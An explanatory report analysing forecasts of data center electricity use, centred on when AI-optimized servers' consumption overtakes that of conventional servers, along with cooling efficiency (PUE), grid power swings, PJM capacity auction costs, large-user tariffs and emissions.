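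Even data centers with a scheduled opening date often miss it. In February 2026, the data company Sightline Climate found that developers planned to open at least 16 GW of large data centers worldwide that year, but only 5 GW was under construction, according to Latitude Media. It expected 30–50% of the projects to be delayed. Semafor reported in *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) that 26% of 110 planned projects were late in 2025 and another 10% had quietly changed their opening dates. The Russian news site ServerNews reported in *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026) that, according to a June finding by the investment bank Jefferies, builders had started work on only half of the US capacity due in 2026.

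Sightline's count probably misses a lot of capacity. The 16 GW was nearly three times what developers built in 2025, which implies they built 5 to 6 GW that year. But AWS alone added 3.8 GW between October 2024 and October 2025, according to ServerNews' *AWS пытается удержать свою облачную корону, наращивая мощности ЦОД* (2026). Large companies can expand existing sites without announcing a new project. Sightline's figures are therefore better evidence of how often projects are late than of how much capacity opens.

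Data center cancellations also doubled in the third quarter of 2026, stopping an estimated $64 billion of planned investment, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). At the IEA's cost per kilowatt, that corresponds to only 1.3 to 1.6 GW of capacity, or more if the $64 billion excludes servers. Developers meanwhile keep proposing new sites, with 84 proposals for data centers of over 100 MW in the first half of the year, according to *Giant data centers 1H26* (Uptime Institute, 2026).

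The money could also run short. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, all but Microsoft spent more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost over $1 trillion in value, partly because investors worried about this spending. If returns are lower than expected, companies may find it harder to borrow for the next round of data centers.

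This risk is greater for 2030 than for 2027. Fitzgerald reported that by the end of September, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already committed to $924 billion of future purchases over several years. In August, Epoch AI examined the expansion of Anthropic, an AI developer, and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in advanced AI computing.

### What companies had switched on by late 2026

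The most direct evidence of how much electricity AI servers already use comes from satellite images and permits, which researchers use to estimate how much of a site is finished. Announcements and spending are poor measures of current use. The IEA studied 21 very large AI data centers in the United States and found that their completed capacity had tripled in 18 months, to over 6 GW by early 2026. That is about 108% growth a year, faster than the 84% Gartner forecasts for AI-optimized servers' electricity use in 2026. But these sites are some of the newest and largest, so they should be growing faster than the whole installed base.

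In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A map in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* showed that, by 18 November, 76 of the 96 large AI sites Epoch AI tracks were operating and 20 were under construction. An operating site may still be far from complete. For example, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reported that OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW running in the United States in April, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029.

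Epoch AI estimates the power a site can draw, which is more than the site actually uses. About 80% of its estimates for individual sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Customers took a record 25 GW of data center capacity in North America in the first half of 2026, according to the property company JLL, cited in ServerNews' *В I полугодии 2026 года ЦОД в Северной Америке* (2026). Much of that is probably space reserved in unfinished buildings, because CBRE, another property company, put the total capacity of its primary markets at only 10.9 GW, according to Vincent's *CBRE* (2026). CBRE's vacancy rate of 1.4% is more informative because it shows that customers rent almost all the space that opens.

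Fitzgerald reported that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, or about 3%, because other companies were late delivering data center capacity.

This evidence shows rapid growth in capacity, but it doesn't measure the electricity AI servers used in 2026, so it can't be used to tell whether consumption grew by, say, 60% or 84%.

### The growth needed for a crossover in 2027

The electricity use of AI-optimized servers must grow by an average of 45% a year over two years to overtake that of conventional servers in 2027. If it reaches 175 TWh in 2026, as Gartner forecasts, it needs to grow only 15% in 2027.

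Servers installed during 2026 would provide that 15% by themselves, because they will run for all of 2027. If consumption rises steadily, AI servers' electricity use would grow from a rate of about 135 TWh a year at the end of 2025, halfway between Gartner's figures for 2025 and 2026, to about 215 TWh a year at the end of 2026. Even if companies added no more AI servers after that, the crossover would still happen in 2027 as long as they kept the existing ones running.

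If 2026 falls short of Gartner's forecast, whether AI-optimized servers still catch up with conventional servers in 2027 depends on the size of the shortfall. Gartner expects AI-optimized servers' annual electricity use to grow by 163 TWh over 2026 and 2027 together, but 64% of that increase, or 105 TWh, would be enough to reach 200 TWh. If conventional servers' use grows by 7% a year, to 221 TWh, AI-optimized servers would need 77% of the forecast increase to match it.

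Sightline estimates that 30–50% of projects will be late. If delays cut Gartner's forecast increase in AI servers' electricity use by 30%, AI servers would use 209 TWh in 2027, more than conventional servers only if conventional servers' use stays nearly flat. If delays cut the increase by 50%, AI servers would use about 177 TWh and would not overtake conventional servers until 2028 at the earliest. These cuts are probably too large, because many late projects open within months and Gartner may already have allowed for delays.

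The next table shows what happens if AI-optimized servers' electricity use grows at a constant rate from Gartner's 2025 figure.

| AI growth per year | Crossover if conventional use grows 1.8% a year | Crossover if conventional use grows 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (Gartner, average to 2027) | 2027 | 2027 |
| 50% (IEA estimate for 2025) | 2027 | 2028 |
| 40% | 2028 | 2028 |
| 30% | 2028 | 2029 |
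| 25–27% (IEA, average to 2030) | 2029 | 2030 |

The last row is unlikely to describe the next two years. At 25% growth, AI servers would add 24 TWh in 2026, compared with Gartner's estimate of 43 TWh in 2025. Companies would have to add much less consumption despite spending much more. Rising prices and delays could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

The IEA's average is also compatible with faster growth at first. If AI servers' electricity use grew by 39% in 2026 and the growth rate then fell by six percentage points each year, their use would still more than triple by 2030. It would overtake that of conventional servers in 2028 if conventional use stayed nearly flat, or in 2029 if conventional use grew by 7% a year. Gartner's date of 2027 remains the most likely, and 2028 is the main alternative if many of the servers bought in 2026 are still waiting for power.

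## How much cooling and other equipment AI servers need

Gartner forecasts that electricity use by cooling and other infrastructure, the third row of its table, will grow by 22.6% in 2026, to 195 TWh, mainly because there will be more servers to support. Electricity use by both kinds of server together will grow by 28%. At that rate the third row would reach 204 TWh, so Gartner's figure includes a small gain in efficiency. This row affects the total and AI's share of it, but not the crossover date, because the crossover compares only servers.

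### How heat leaves a server

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. In an air-cooled data center, fans inside each server blow air across the chips, and larger units in the room cool that air with chilled water. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, takes the heat out of the water, and a cooling tower releases that heat outdoors by evaporation.

AI data centers increasingly use direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which liquid flows through metal plates attached to the processors. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a system. The liquid carries heat from the rack to a heat exchanger, which passes it to a separate water loop that releases it outdoors. Some heat still escapes into the room, so a liquid-cooled data center also needs some air conditioning. Ko and colleagues assume that this share is 20%.

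Liquid cooling became necessary because chipmakers have been increasing the power drawn by each rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. The IEA estimates that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold from 2020 to 2025 and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. A rack of Nvidia chips from 2020 drew about 13 kW, while a rack of its Blackwell chips draws 130 kW, and the company has announced racks of 600 kW.

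Removing 130 kW of heat with a coolant that warms by 10°C takes almost 11 cubic meters of air or about 3 liters of water per second. Fans can't practically push that much air through one cabinet.

Rack density changes how operators remove heat, but not how much heat the servers produce. Ten racks of 13 kW produce as much heat as one rack of 130 kW, so denser racks alone are no reason for Gartner's third row to grow. Most data centers are also far below 130 kW per rack. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 76% of operators had no rack of 30 kW or more.

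### Power lost on the way to the chip

The grid delivers alternating current at high voltage, while chips need direct current at around one volt. Equipment converts the power in several steps, and each step turns some of it into heat, which the cooling system has to remove.

One such step is the backup power system, which Ko and colleagues assume is 94% efficient, losing 6.4 kWh for every 100 kWh that reaches the servers. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, assume 99% for the best current systems, a loss of 1 kWh.

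The IEA expects the densest AI data centers to move from 400-volt alternating current to 800-volt direct current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power. Since cable losses rise with the square of the current, a cable a quarter of the size can deliver that power with the same losses. Direct current also removes some conversion steps. But many data centers will keep the older design, so the change will do little to reduce Gartner's figures for 2026 and 2027.

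### Why the third row looks too large

In Gartner's figures, data centers use 1.55 times as much electricity as their servers alone in 2025, and 1.53 times as much in both 2026 and 2027. Other equipment therefore uses more than half a kilowatt-hour for each kilowatt-hour that servers use.

Gartner's third row grows by 36 TWh, which seems high for AI. Smith and colleagues put the average PUE of US facilities serving AI at 1.145 in 2024 and 1.136 in 2030. At 1.145, the 80 TWh that AI-optimized servers add in 2026 would need only about 12 TWh for cooling and power losses.

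The row presumably includes storage and networking equipment, which would explain part of the difference. PUE counts this as computing equipment, so dividing total electricity by server electricity alone gives a higher number than PUE. Smith and colleagues project that in 2030 all servers together will use about 65.5% of data center electricity. The total is therefore about 1.53 times server electricity, the same as Gartner's ratio, although the average PUE is only 1.36. Storage and networking, at about 8% of the total, account for the difference.

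This is still an inference. Gartner may count this equipment with the servers, and the IEA uses almost the same label, "cooling and other infrastructure", for a category that excludes storage and networking.

But the IEA's April 2025 projection fits this reading. About 30% of the growth it projects in consumption comes from equipment other than servers, which implies roughly 0.44 kWh of other consumption for each additional kilowatt-hour used by servers. Gartner's figures for 2026 give the same ratio, with 36 TWh of other consumption for 82 TWh of server growth.

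Storage and networking don't explain the whole gap, though. At Smith and colleagues' proportions, 82 TWh of server growth would come with about 10 TWh for storage and networking. At a PUE of 1.145, cooling and power losses for all this equipment would add 13 TWh. The third row would then grow by 23 TWh instead of 36. To reach 36 TWh, the additional equipment would need an average PUE of about 1.28.

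That is plausible if many AI servers are in ordinary data centers, and Smith and colleagues' figures suggest they are. If every US AI server ran at a PUE of 1.136 in 2030, all other equipment would need an average PUE of about 2.0 to bring the national figure to 1.36. But the national average had already fallen to 1.55 by 2018. So 1.136 probably describes efficient facilities built for AI, and many AI servers will run elsewhere.

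Gartner's 2027 figures are harder to explain. The third row grows by 24.6% that year, slightly faster than server electricity, and the same calculation gives a PUE of 1.38 for the additional equipment, even though new AI data centers should be getting more efficient. Gartner may expect storage and networking to grow faster than servers, or more data centers to be built in hot places, but it doesn't explain the figures in its public releases.

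### What surveys and operators report

Donnellan and colleagues found an average PUE of 1.52 in 2026, down from 1.54 in 2025. These averages are very close to Gartner's ratios, so another possible explanation for the third row is that Gartner multiplied its server electricity by an industry average PUE. Gartner can't have used the 2026 survey, which came out a month after its forecast, but earlier editions gave similar averages.

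If Gartner did this, the row covers only cooling and power losses, and its figure is too high because the survey average gives a small company's server room the same weight as a giant cloud data center. When larger sites count for more, the average falls to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

Multiplying Gartner's 370 TWh of server electricity in 2026 by 1.36 gives 503 TWh, which is 62 TWh less than its forecast for all data centers. But this excludes storage and networking, and adding them in Smith and colleagues' proportions brings the total to about 565 TWh, the same as Gartner's forecast. So if Gartner used the wrong average and also left out storage and networking, its total could still be about right because the two errors would cancel out.

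| What the figure covers | Year | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Average site, Donnellan and colleagues | 2026 | 1.52 |
| The same survey, weighted by size, Uptime Institute | 2026 | 1.36 |
| All US data centers, Smith and colleagues | 2024 | 1.45 |
| US facilities serving AI, Smith and colleagues | 2024 | 1.145 |
| Google's data centers | 2025 | 1.09 |
| Best current liquid cooling, simulated, Zhang and colleagues | – | 1.07–1.08 |

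Google reports that its data centers use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average. That matches a comparison with the survey's simple average of 1.54 for 2025. Compared with the size-weighted average of 1.36, they would use 75% less.

Companies like Google have an advantage because they control both the servers and the buildings, so they can choose servers that tolerate warmer conditions and design the cooling around them. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study funded by Amazon's cloud business, points out that a company that rents space to many customers has to cool whatever equipment those customers bring.

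### Why PUE can fall while cooling electricity rises

PUE measures overhead, such as cooling and power losses, per unit of computing electricity, so it can improve while total overhead grows. Smith and colleagues expect the average US PUE to fall from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030. Overhead per kilowatt-hour of computing falls by a fifth, but computing equipment uses 3.6 times as much electricity, so total overhead rises from about 60 to 172 TWh.

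Even very efficient companies have this problem. Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. At that growth rate, a company with a PUE of 1.09 would have to cut it to about 1.06 within a year to keep its overhead flat.

The average PUE can also fall when new data centers with a low PUE open, even if no existing building becomes more efficient. Smith and colleagues attribute the recent US improvement mainly to this kind of change in the mix of data centers, especially the shift towards liquid-cooled AI sites.

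Old data centers that stay open slow the decline. Donnellan and colleagues found that 27% of respondents work in one more than 15 years old. Strong demand, expensive equipment and long delivery times give operators reasons to keep these sites running. Donnellan and colleagues also expect more construction in subtropical and desert regions, where cooling takes more energy, to slow improvement over the next few years.

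### How much liquid cooling and warmer water can save

Zhang and colleagues simulated cooling systems in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. At typical temperatures, liquid cooling used 25–56% less cooling energy than air cooling.

Much of the potential saving comes from running without a chiller. Water that is hotter than the outdoor air can release its heat without refrigeration, so the warmer the water supplied to the racks, the less often the chiller has to run. Zhang and colleagues found that cooling towers could do without chillers almost all year in every climate zone if the racks were supplied with water at 33°C. Dry coolers, which work like car radiators and don't evaporate water, needed 49°C. The one exception was Abu Dhabi, which needed 34°C with cooling towers and 50°C with dry coolers.

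Ko and colleagues modeled a data center in hot, humid Tampa, Florida, with up to about 2,100 kW of computing equipment. During one summer week, the chiller and cooling tower in a cold-water design drew 260 to 386 kW, while the fan of a dry cooler using 45°C water drew only 9 to 17 kW.

Over a full year, switching from air cooling to this warm-water design cut PUE from 1.43 to 1.25 and total electricity use by 38%. The lower PUE alone would account for a saving of only about 13%. Most of the rest comes from removing the fans inside the servers. These fans count as computing equipment in PUE, so removing them saves electricity without improving the ratio. This saving would presumably appear in the server rows of Gartner's table.

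Most data centers would probably save less than 38%. That figure implies that fans use about 29% of an air-cooled server's electricity, and the saving shrinks if they use less. Ko and colleagues also assume that servers draw the same power however warm the water is.

Hotter chips leak more current and use more electricity. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this effect using measurements from a GPU server, and found that the water temperature with the lowest PUE often did not give the lowest total consumption. With cooling towers, the best temperature for total consumption was 31°C in Hong Kong but only 21°C in San Francisco, where the outdoor air is cool enough that warmer water saves little. Hot chips may also slow themselves down. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) warns that the resulting delays often cancel out the initial savings in cooling energy.

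Newer chips may reduce this penalty. Nvidia designed its Rubin generation to be cooled with water at up to 45°C, but Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the chips use more power at that temperature.

Operators also have to weigh electricity use against water use. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, cooling towers used 0.38 to 2.63 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, with the highest figures in hot, dry climates. Dry coolers used none, and at high enough water temperatures they also needed slightly less electricity.

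The possible saving in Gartner's forecast is modest. Assuming the third row includes storage and networking, it would grow by about 17 TWh instead of 36 if all the equipment added in 2026 reached a PUE of 1.08. Data centers would then use about 546 TWh that year, 3% less than Gartner expects, and the share used by AI-optimized servers would be 32% instead of 31%.

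## What the shift means for grids, operators and users

Emissions and the need for new power plants depend mainly on data centers' total consumption, because a power plant burns the same fuel for a kilowatt-hour whichever server uses it. The type of server matters more to the local grid, because AI servers can change their power draw much faster than conventional ones and developers put them in much larger sites.

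### Sudden swings in power draw

The servers in a conventional data center do many unrelated jobs, so the fluctuations in their power use largely cancel out. The chips that train an AI model work in step, all calculating, then pausing to exchange results, then calculating again. The IEA reports that the power use of AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than 50% of their rated capacity within a second. In one documented case, the power use of part of a data center that trained AI models rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

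Gas turbines can't follow such a swing. The fast-starting type that many developers choose can change its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 30 MW turbine would take 96 seconds to add 24 MW. A battery could cover the gap while the turbine caught up. It would need to deliver a lot of power, up to 24 MW, but little stored energy, about 320 kilowatt-hours in total, which is roughly what eleven American households use in a day.

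When a data center's draw from the grid changes, many power plants share the adjustment, but large swings can still disturb the voltage nearby. Some grid operators now limit how fast large customers may change their draw.

Data centers use capacitors, which charge and discharge almost instantly, to absorb the fastest swings in power demand. This reduces wear on the lithium-ion batteries that handle the slower swings. Software can also run useless calculations on the chips during pauses, which steadies the load but wastes electricity.

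The IEA estimates that data centers had about 5 GW of large batteries in 2025 and will have 20–25 GW by 2030, around half of it in the United States. That would be about a tenth of the 226 GW of data center capacity it projects for 2030. These battery estimates exclude the backup batteries that keep servers running through a power cut, whose capacity the IEA expects to grow by more than 100 GW. With the right incentives, operators could also use the larger batteries to support the grid when demand is high. Supply is one risk, because China has about 99% of the manufacturing capacity for the most common type.

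The best-documented swings in power demand come from training. The IEA says inference, or running finished models, also causes swings, but requests from many separate users probably produce a steadier load. Inference should account for most of AI servers' power use by 2030, so demand at a typical AI data center may swing less than the training example suggests.

### Where the load is

In November 2025, Gartner said that the United States and China would account for more than two-thirds of data centers' electricity demand. It forecast that data centers' share of electricity consumption would rise from 4% in 2025 to 7.8% in 2030 in the United States, and from 2.7% to 5% in Europe. Gartner has since raised its forecast of global data center demand for 2030, so its forecasts of these shares have probably risen too.

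The IEA publishes its regional figures in terawatt-hours.

| IEA Base Case | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 224 | 426 | 90% |
| China | 117 | 277 | 137% |
| Europe | 72 | 114 | 58% |
| World | 485 | 945 | 95% |

The United States and China together account for 70% of the IEA's total in 2025 and 74% in 2030, which agrees with Gartner. But Gartner expects more moderate growth in China, while the IEA expects faster growth there than in the United States. Gartner also considers China better prepared because of its more efficient servers and better infrastructure planning.

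Gartner's starting point for the United States, 4% of electricity in 2025, looks low. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, which puts the national total at about 4,100 TWh. At that total, Gartner's 4% would be roughly 165 TWh, while the IEA estimates 224 TWh for 2025 and Smith and colleagues estimate 234 TWh.

TechRadar's *The new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins* gives a US figure of 204 TWh for 2026, or 36% of Gartner's world total. Gartner's June release doesn't include this number, but it fits the 4% share, since 165 TWh is 37% of Gartner's total for 2025. Smith and colleagues project about 302 TWh for 2026. Their US figures therefore support Gartner's world total less than they seemed to, because Gartner apparently assigns much more of that total to other countries. Smith and colleagues' 11.8% for the US share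 in 2030 comes from a more detailed method than Gartner's 7.8%, but it may be too high if fewer chips arrive than they assume.

National averages also hide how unevenly data centers are spread. About 60% of the world's capacity is in clusters, which the IEA defines as at least 500 MW of data centers within 100 km of each other. That share will pass 65% when the sites now under construction open.

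AI has changed the size of individual data center sites more than their location. Data center clusters formed long before the AI boom, around customers, fiber-optic networks and tax breaks. AI training doesn't need to be close to users, so it could move to places with spare power, but 19 of the 21 very large American AI sites that the IEA studied are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Their planned capacities range from 600 MW to 5 GW, and many will use far more power than the nearby city.

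### Scarce power and ordinary data center customers

Gartner warns that grids will be unable to supply future data center construction by 2030, "affecting all data center users". In its forecast, conventional servers add almost nothing to electricity demand, but the companies that use them need some of the same buildings, grid connections and parts as AI companies.

So far, the evidence that ordinary customers are suffering is indirect, and it doesn't establish that a lack of power has pushed conventional customers out. Conventional servers have become much more expensive, but mainly because of a shortage of parts. The very low vacancy rate in the main North American markets leaves little choice for anyone who needs space, but it doesn't show who is losing out. Amazon's cloud capacity for 2027 is nearly sold out, but that doesn't include EC2, which many ordinary customers use. Rents and waiting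 times for small tenants in crowded markets would be a better test.

Unused reservations could make the problem worse. Operators often reserve more grid capacity than they need at first, because they install servers gradually and fear they won't be able to get more power later. The IEA cites research finding that hyperscale data centers used an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity and smaller colocation sites used 57%. In a congested area, this unused capacity can keep other customers from connecting.

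Gartner analyst Linglan Wang advises companies to prioritize efficiency upgrades, secure grid access, and invest in efficient cooling and edge computing.

Efficiency and better cooling are the safest of these recommendations. They cut the electricity bill and make room for more servers on an existing grid connection. A site with a 10 MW connection can power about 6.7 MW of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.5, and 7.7 MW, or 15% more, at a PUE of 1.3. This assumes that cooling and other overhead take the same share of power at peak times as over the whole year. They usually take more on hot days, so an operator would need to use the worst-case PUE.

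Securing grid access early makes sense for one company, but if every company does it, the queue gets longer. A company could also accept a connection that the grid operator can interrupt when power is short. The IEA calculated that existing electricity systems could accommodate all the data centers it expects through 2035 if those centers could draw less power from the grid for 0.1–1% of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours. During those hours, the centers could run on batteries or generators, reduce cooling, or postpone some computing.

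AI training is easier to postpone than card payments or hospital records, but it's expensive to interrupt because the accelerators cost far more than the electricity they use. Colocation companies often don't know which of their tenants' jobs can wait, and their contracts may penalize interruptions. The IEA thinks operators are more likely to agree to interruptions in return for a faster grid connection than for money.

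Some data center operators may have no choice about cutting back. In July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 US states and Washington, DC, proposed plans to curtail data centers' power use (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

Edge computing processes data on or near the device that produces it instead of in a distant data center. This can take load away from a crowded cluster, but it may increase total consumption. If an edge site were as inefficient as the average in-house data center, which has a PUE of 1.89 compared with 1.13 for hyperscale sites, it would use 67% more electricity than a hyperscale site for the same computing. Edge computing is therefore better suited to easing local power shortages or providing fast responses than to curbing rising consumption.

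### Whether data centers raise electricity prices

New demand can raise or lower electricity prices. Power plants and grids cost about the same to own whether they are busy or idle, and the IEA estimates that recovering this investment usually accounts for 40–60% of an electricity system's costs.

Suppose a power system has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh a year, so its fixed costs are $100 per megawatt-hour. If new data centers buy another 1 TWh a year and the system needs no new equipment, that figure falls to about $91. If supplying them requires new power plants and lines that cost another $200 million a year, it rises to about $109.

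One advantage of data centers as customers is that their average draw is typically 75–90% of their peak, which keeps power plants and lines busy. But they also draw power when everyone else needs it most, and the grid may have to provide for capacity they have reserved but don't yet use.

The IEA found no clear relationship between growth in electricity demand and changes in retail prices from 2019 to 2024. US states where demand grew faster generally didn't have larger price increases. This is good evidence that growth doesn't always raise prices, but weak evidence about the effects of the current boom, because AI servers still used relatively little electricity in 2024 and state averages can hide local increases.

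Texas and PJM now seem to be diverging. In March 2026, prices in Texas contracts for future electricity delivery were fairly flat through 2030, despite the enormous number of data center requests there. Traders apparently expected new solar, wind and batteries to keep up with demand, or doubted that many of the data centers would open.

### The PJM capacity auction

PJM's territory includes northern Virginia, the world's largest data center cluster. To make sure it has enough power at peak times, PJM pays power plants to be available, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and buys the capacity in an auction. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

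The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Temporary caps kept the last three from going higher.

| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 |
| 2025 | $269.92 |
| 2026 | $329.17 |
| 2027 | $333.44 |
| 2028 | $325.00 |

In the latest of these auctions, in July 2026, PJM (2026) bought 138,318 MW from power plants and from customers who agreed to cut their use. At $325 per megawatt per day, the total for the year is $16.4 billion. PJM still ended up 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. The shortfall in the previous auction was about 6,500 MW, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*.

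Carrier Management (2026) reported that PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed $6.3 billion of the cost to data centers. That is 38% of the total, which means data centers made capacity 62% more expensive than it would otherwise have been. It works out to about $94 for the year for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses will pay part of it.

Much of the money may be for data centers that don't exist yet. According to Utility Dive, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the costs from the previous auction, in December 2025, to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built. Customers could pay for demand that never arrives. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes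 data centers out of the forecast.

Others put more of the blame on PJM. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that higher bills come mainly from how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. It estimates that modeling errors alone cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The State of New Jersey found that investors hesitate to build power plants because they can't tell how fast data centers will grow or how PJM will change its rules.

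These explanations are compatible, because a higher demand forecast raises prices most when the supply of power plants can't respond. The monitor estimates that data centers added $6.3 billion in costs under PJM's existing rules, and better rules might have made the same demand cheaper to meet. It would be wrong to add this figure to Boswall and colleagues' estimate, because the two may cover some of the same costs.

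Capacity is also only part of the wholesale bill. Howland (2026) reports in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that PJM's total wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor covered in August, with data centers accounting for 9% of the total. The increase was about $17.9 billion, and the data centers' share of the total was about $5.1 billion. Even if that whole share were new, data centers would explain less than a third of the increase, unless the monitor's figure leaves out their effect on other customers' prices.

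A sudden 5 GW of conventional servers would raise the auction price just as much as 5 GW of AI servers, but AI is the reason demand is growing so quickly.

### Special tariffs for large users

Regulators can make data centers pay more of the costs they cause. From January 2027, Virginia will have a separate electricity rate class for customers that need more than 25 MW and use it steadily. These customers will have to make long-term commitments, pay for a minimum amount of capacity even if they don't use it, and pay a fee if they leave early. This makes other customers less likely to pay for lines and substations that the utility built for a data center that opens late or closes.

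The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centers above 5 MW about twice what large customers pay now. That would raise more money, but because the rate is charged per kilowatt-hour, it wouldn't protect other customers if a data center never opened. Minimum payments and exit fees do protect them, and Ohio Power's experience suggests that these charges also discourage speculative requests.

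Such tariffs can't fully protect households in PJM, because an inflated demand forecast raises the capacity price for everyone. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM has proposed an additional "backstop" auction to fill its shortfall, and has said that the auction's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts.

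### Emissions

The IEA projects that data center emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the world electricity sector's total. It expects data centers to use around 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from about 1.7% in 2025. If the IEA's 945 TWh for 2030 is 3%, Gartner's forecast of over 1,200 TWh would be almost 4%. With the same mix of power sources, emissions in 2030 would be at least 27% higher than the IEA projects.

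The IEA expects fossil fuels to supply about half of data centers' electricity in 2030, with natural gas at around 30% and coal at about 20%. Renewables would supply more than a third and nuclear power most of the rest. Faster growth could make the mix dirtier if developers turn to gas because they can't wait for a grid connection. Gartner expects gas to be the main source in the near term, with small nuclear reactors, geothermal power and green hydrogen becoming viable for on-site power by the end of the decade. The IEA doesn't expect the first commercial small reactors until around 2030, so these reactors will do little to cut emissions before then.

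Technology companies have signed contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost half of what data centers use. These contracts help pay for wind and solar farms, but the farms may be far away or may not produce power when the data centers need it. At night, a data center with a solar contract may still run on gas or coal. Google and Microsoft aim by 2030 to match their consumption with low-emissions electricity every hour, a much stricter test than matching it over a year.

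AI could also reduce energy use elsewhere, for example by helping factories and buildings waste less. The IEA estimates that existing applications could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That equals 3,750 TWh, about three times what data centers would use that year in the Base Case, though much of the saving would be fuel rather than electricity. The IEA doesn't include this saving in its main energy scenarios. To achieve it, companies would have to overcome a lack of data, skills and digital equipment. Many of these applications use small, specialized models that need little computing, so the savings don't depend on most of the AI servers in Gartner's forecast.
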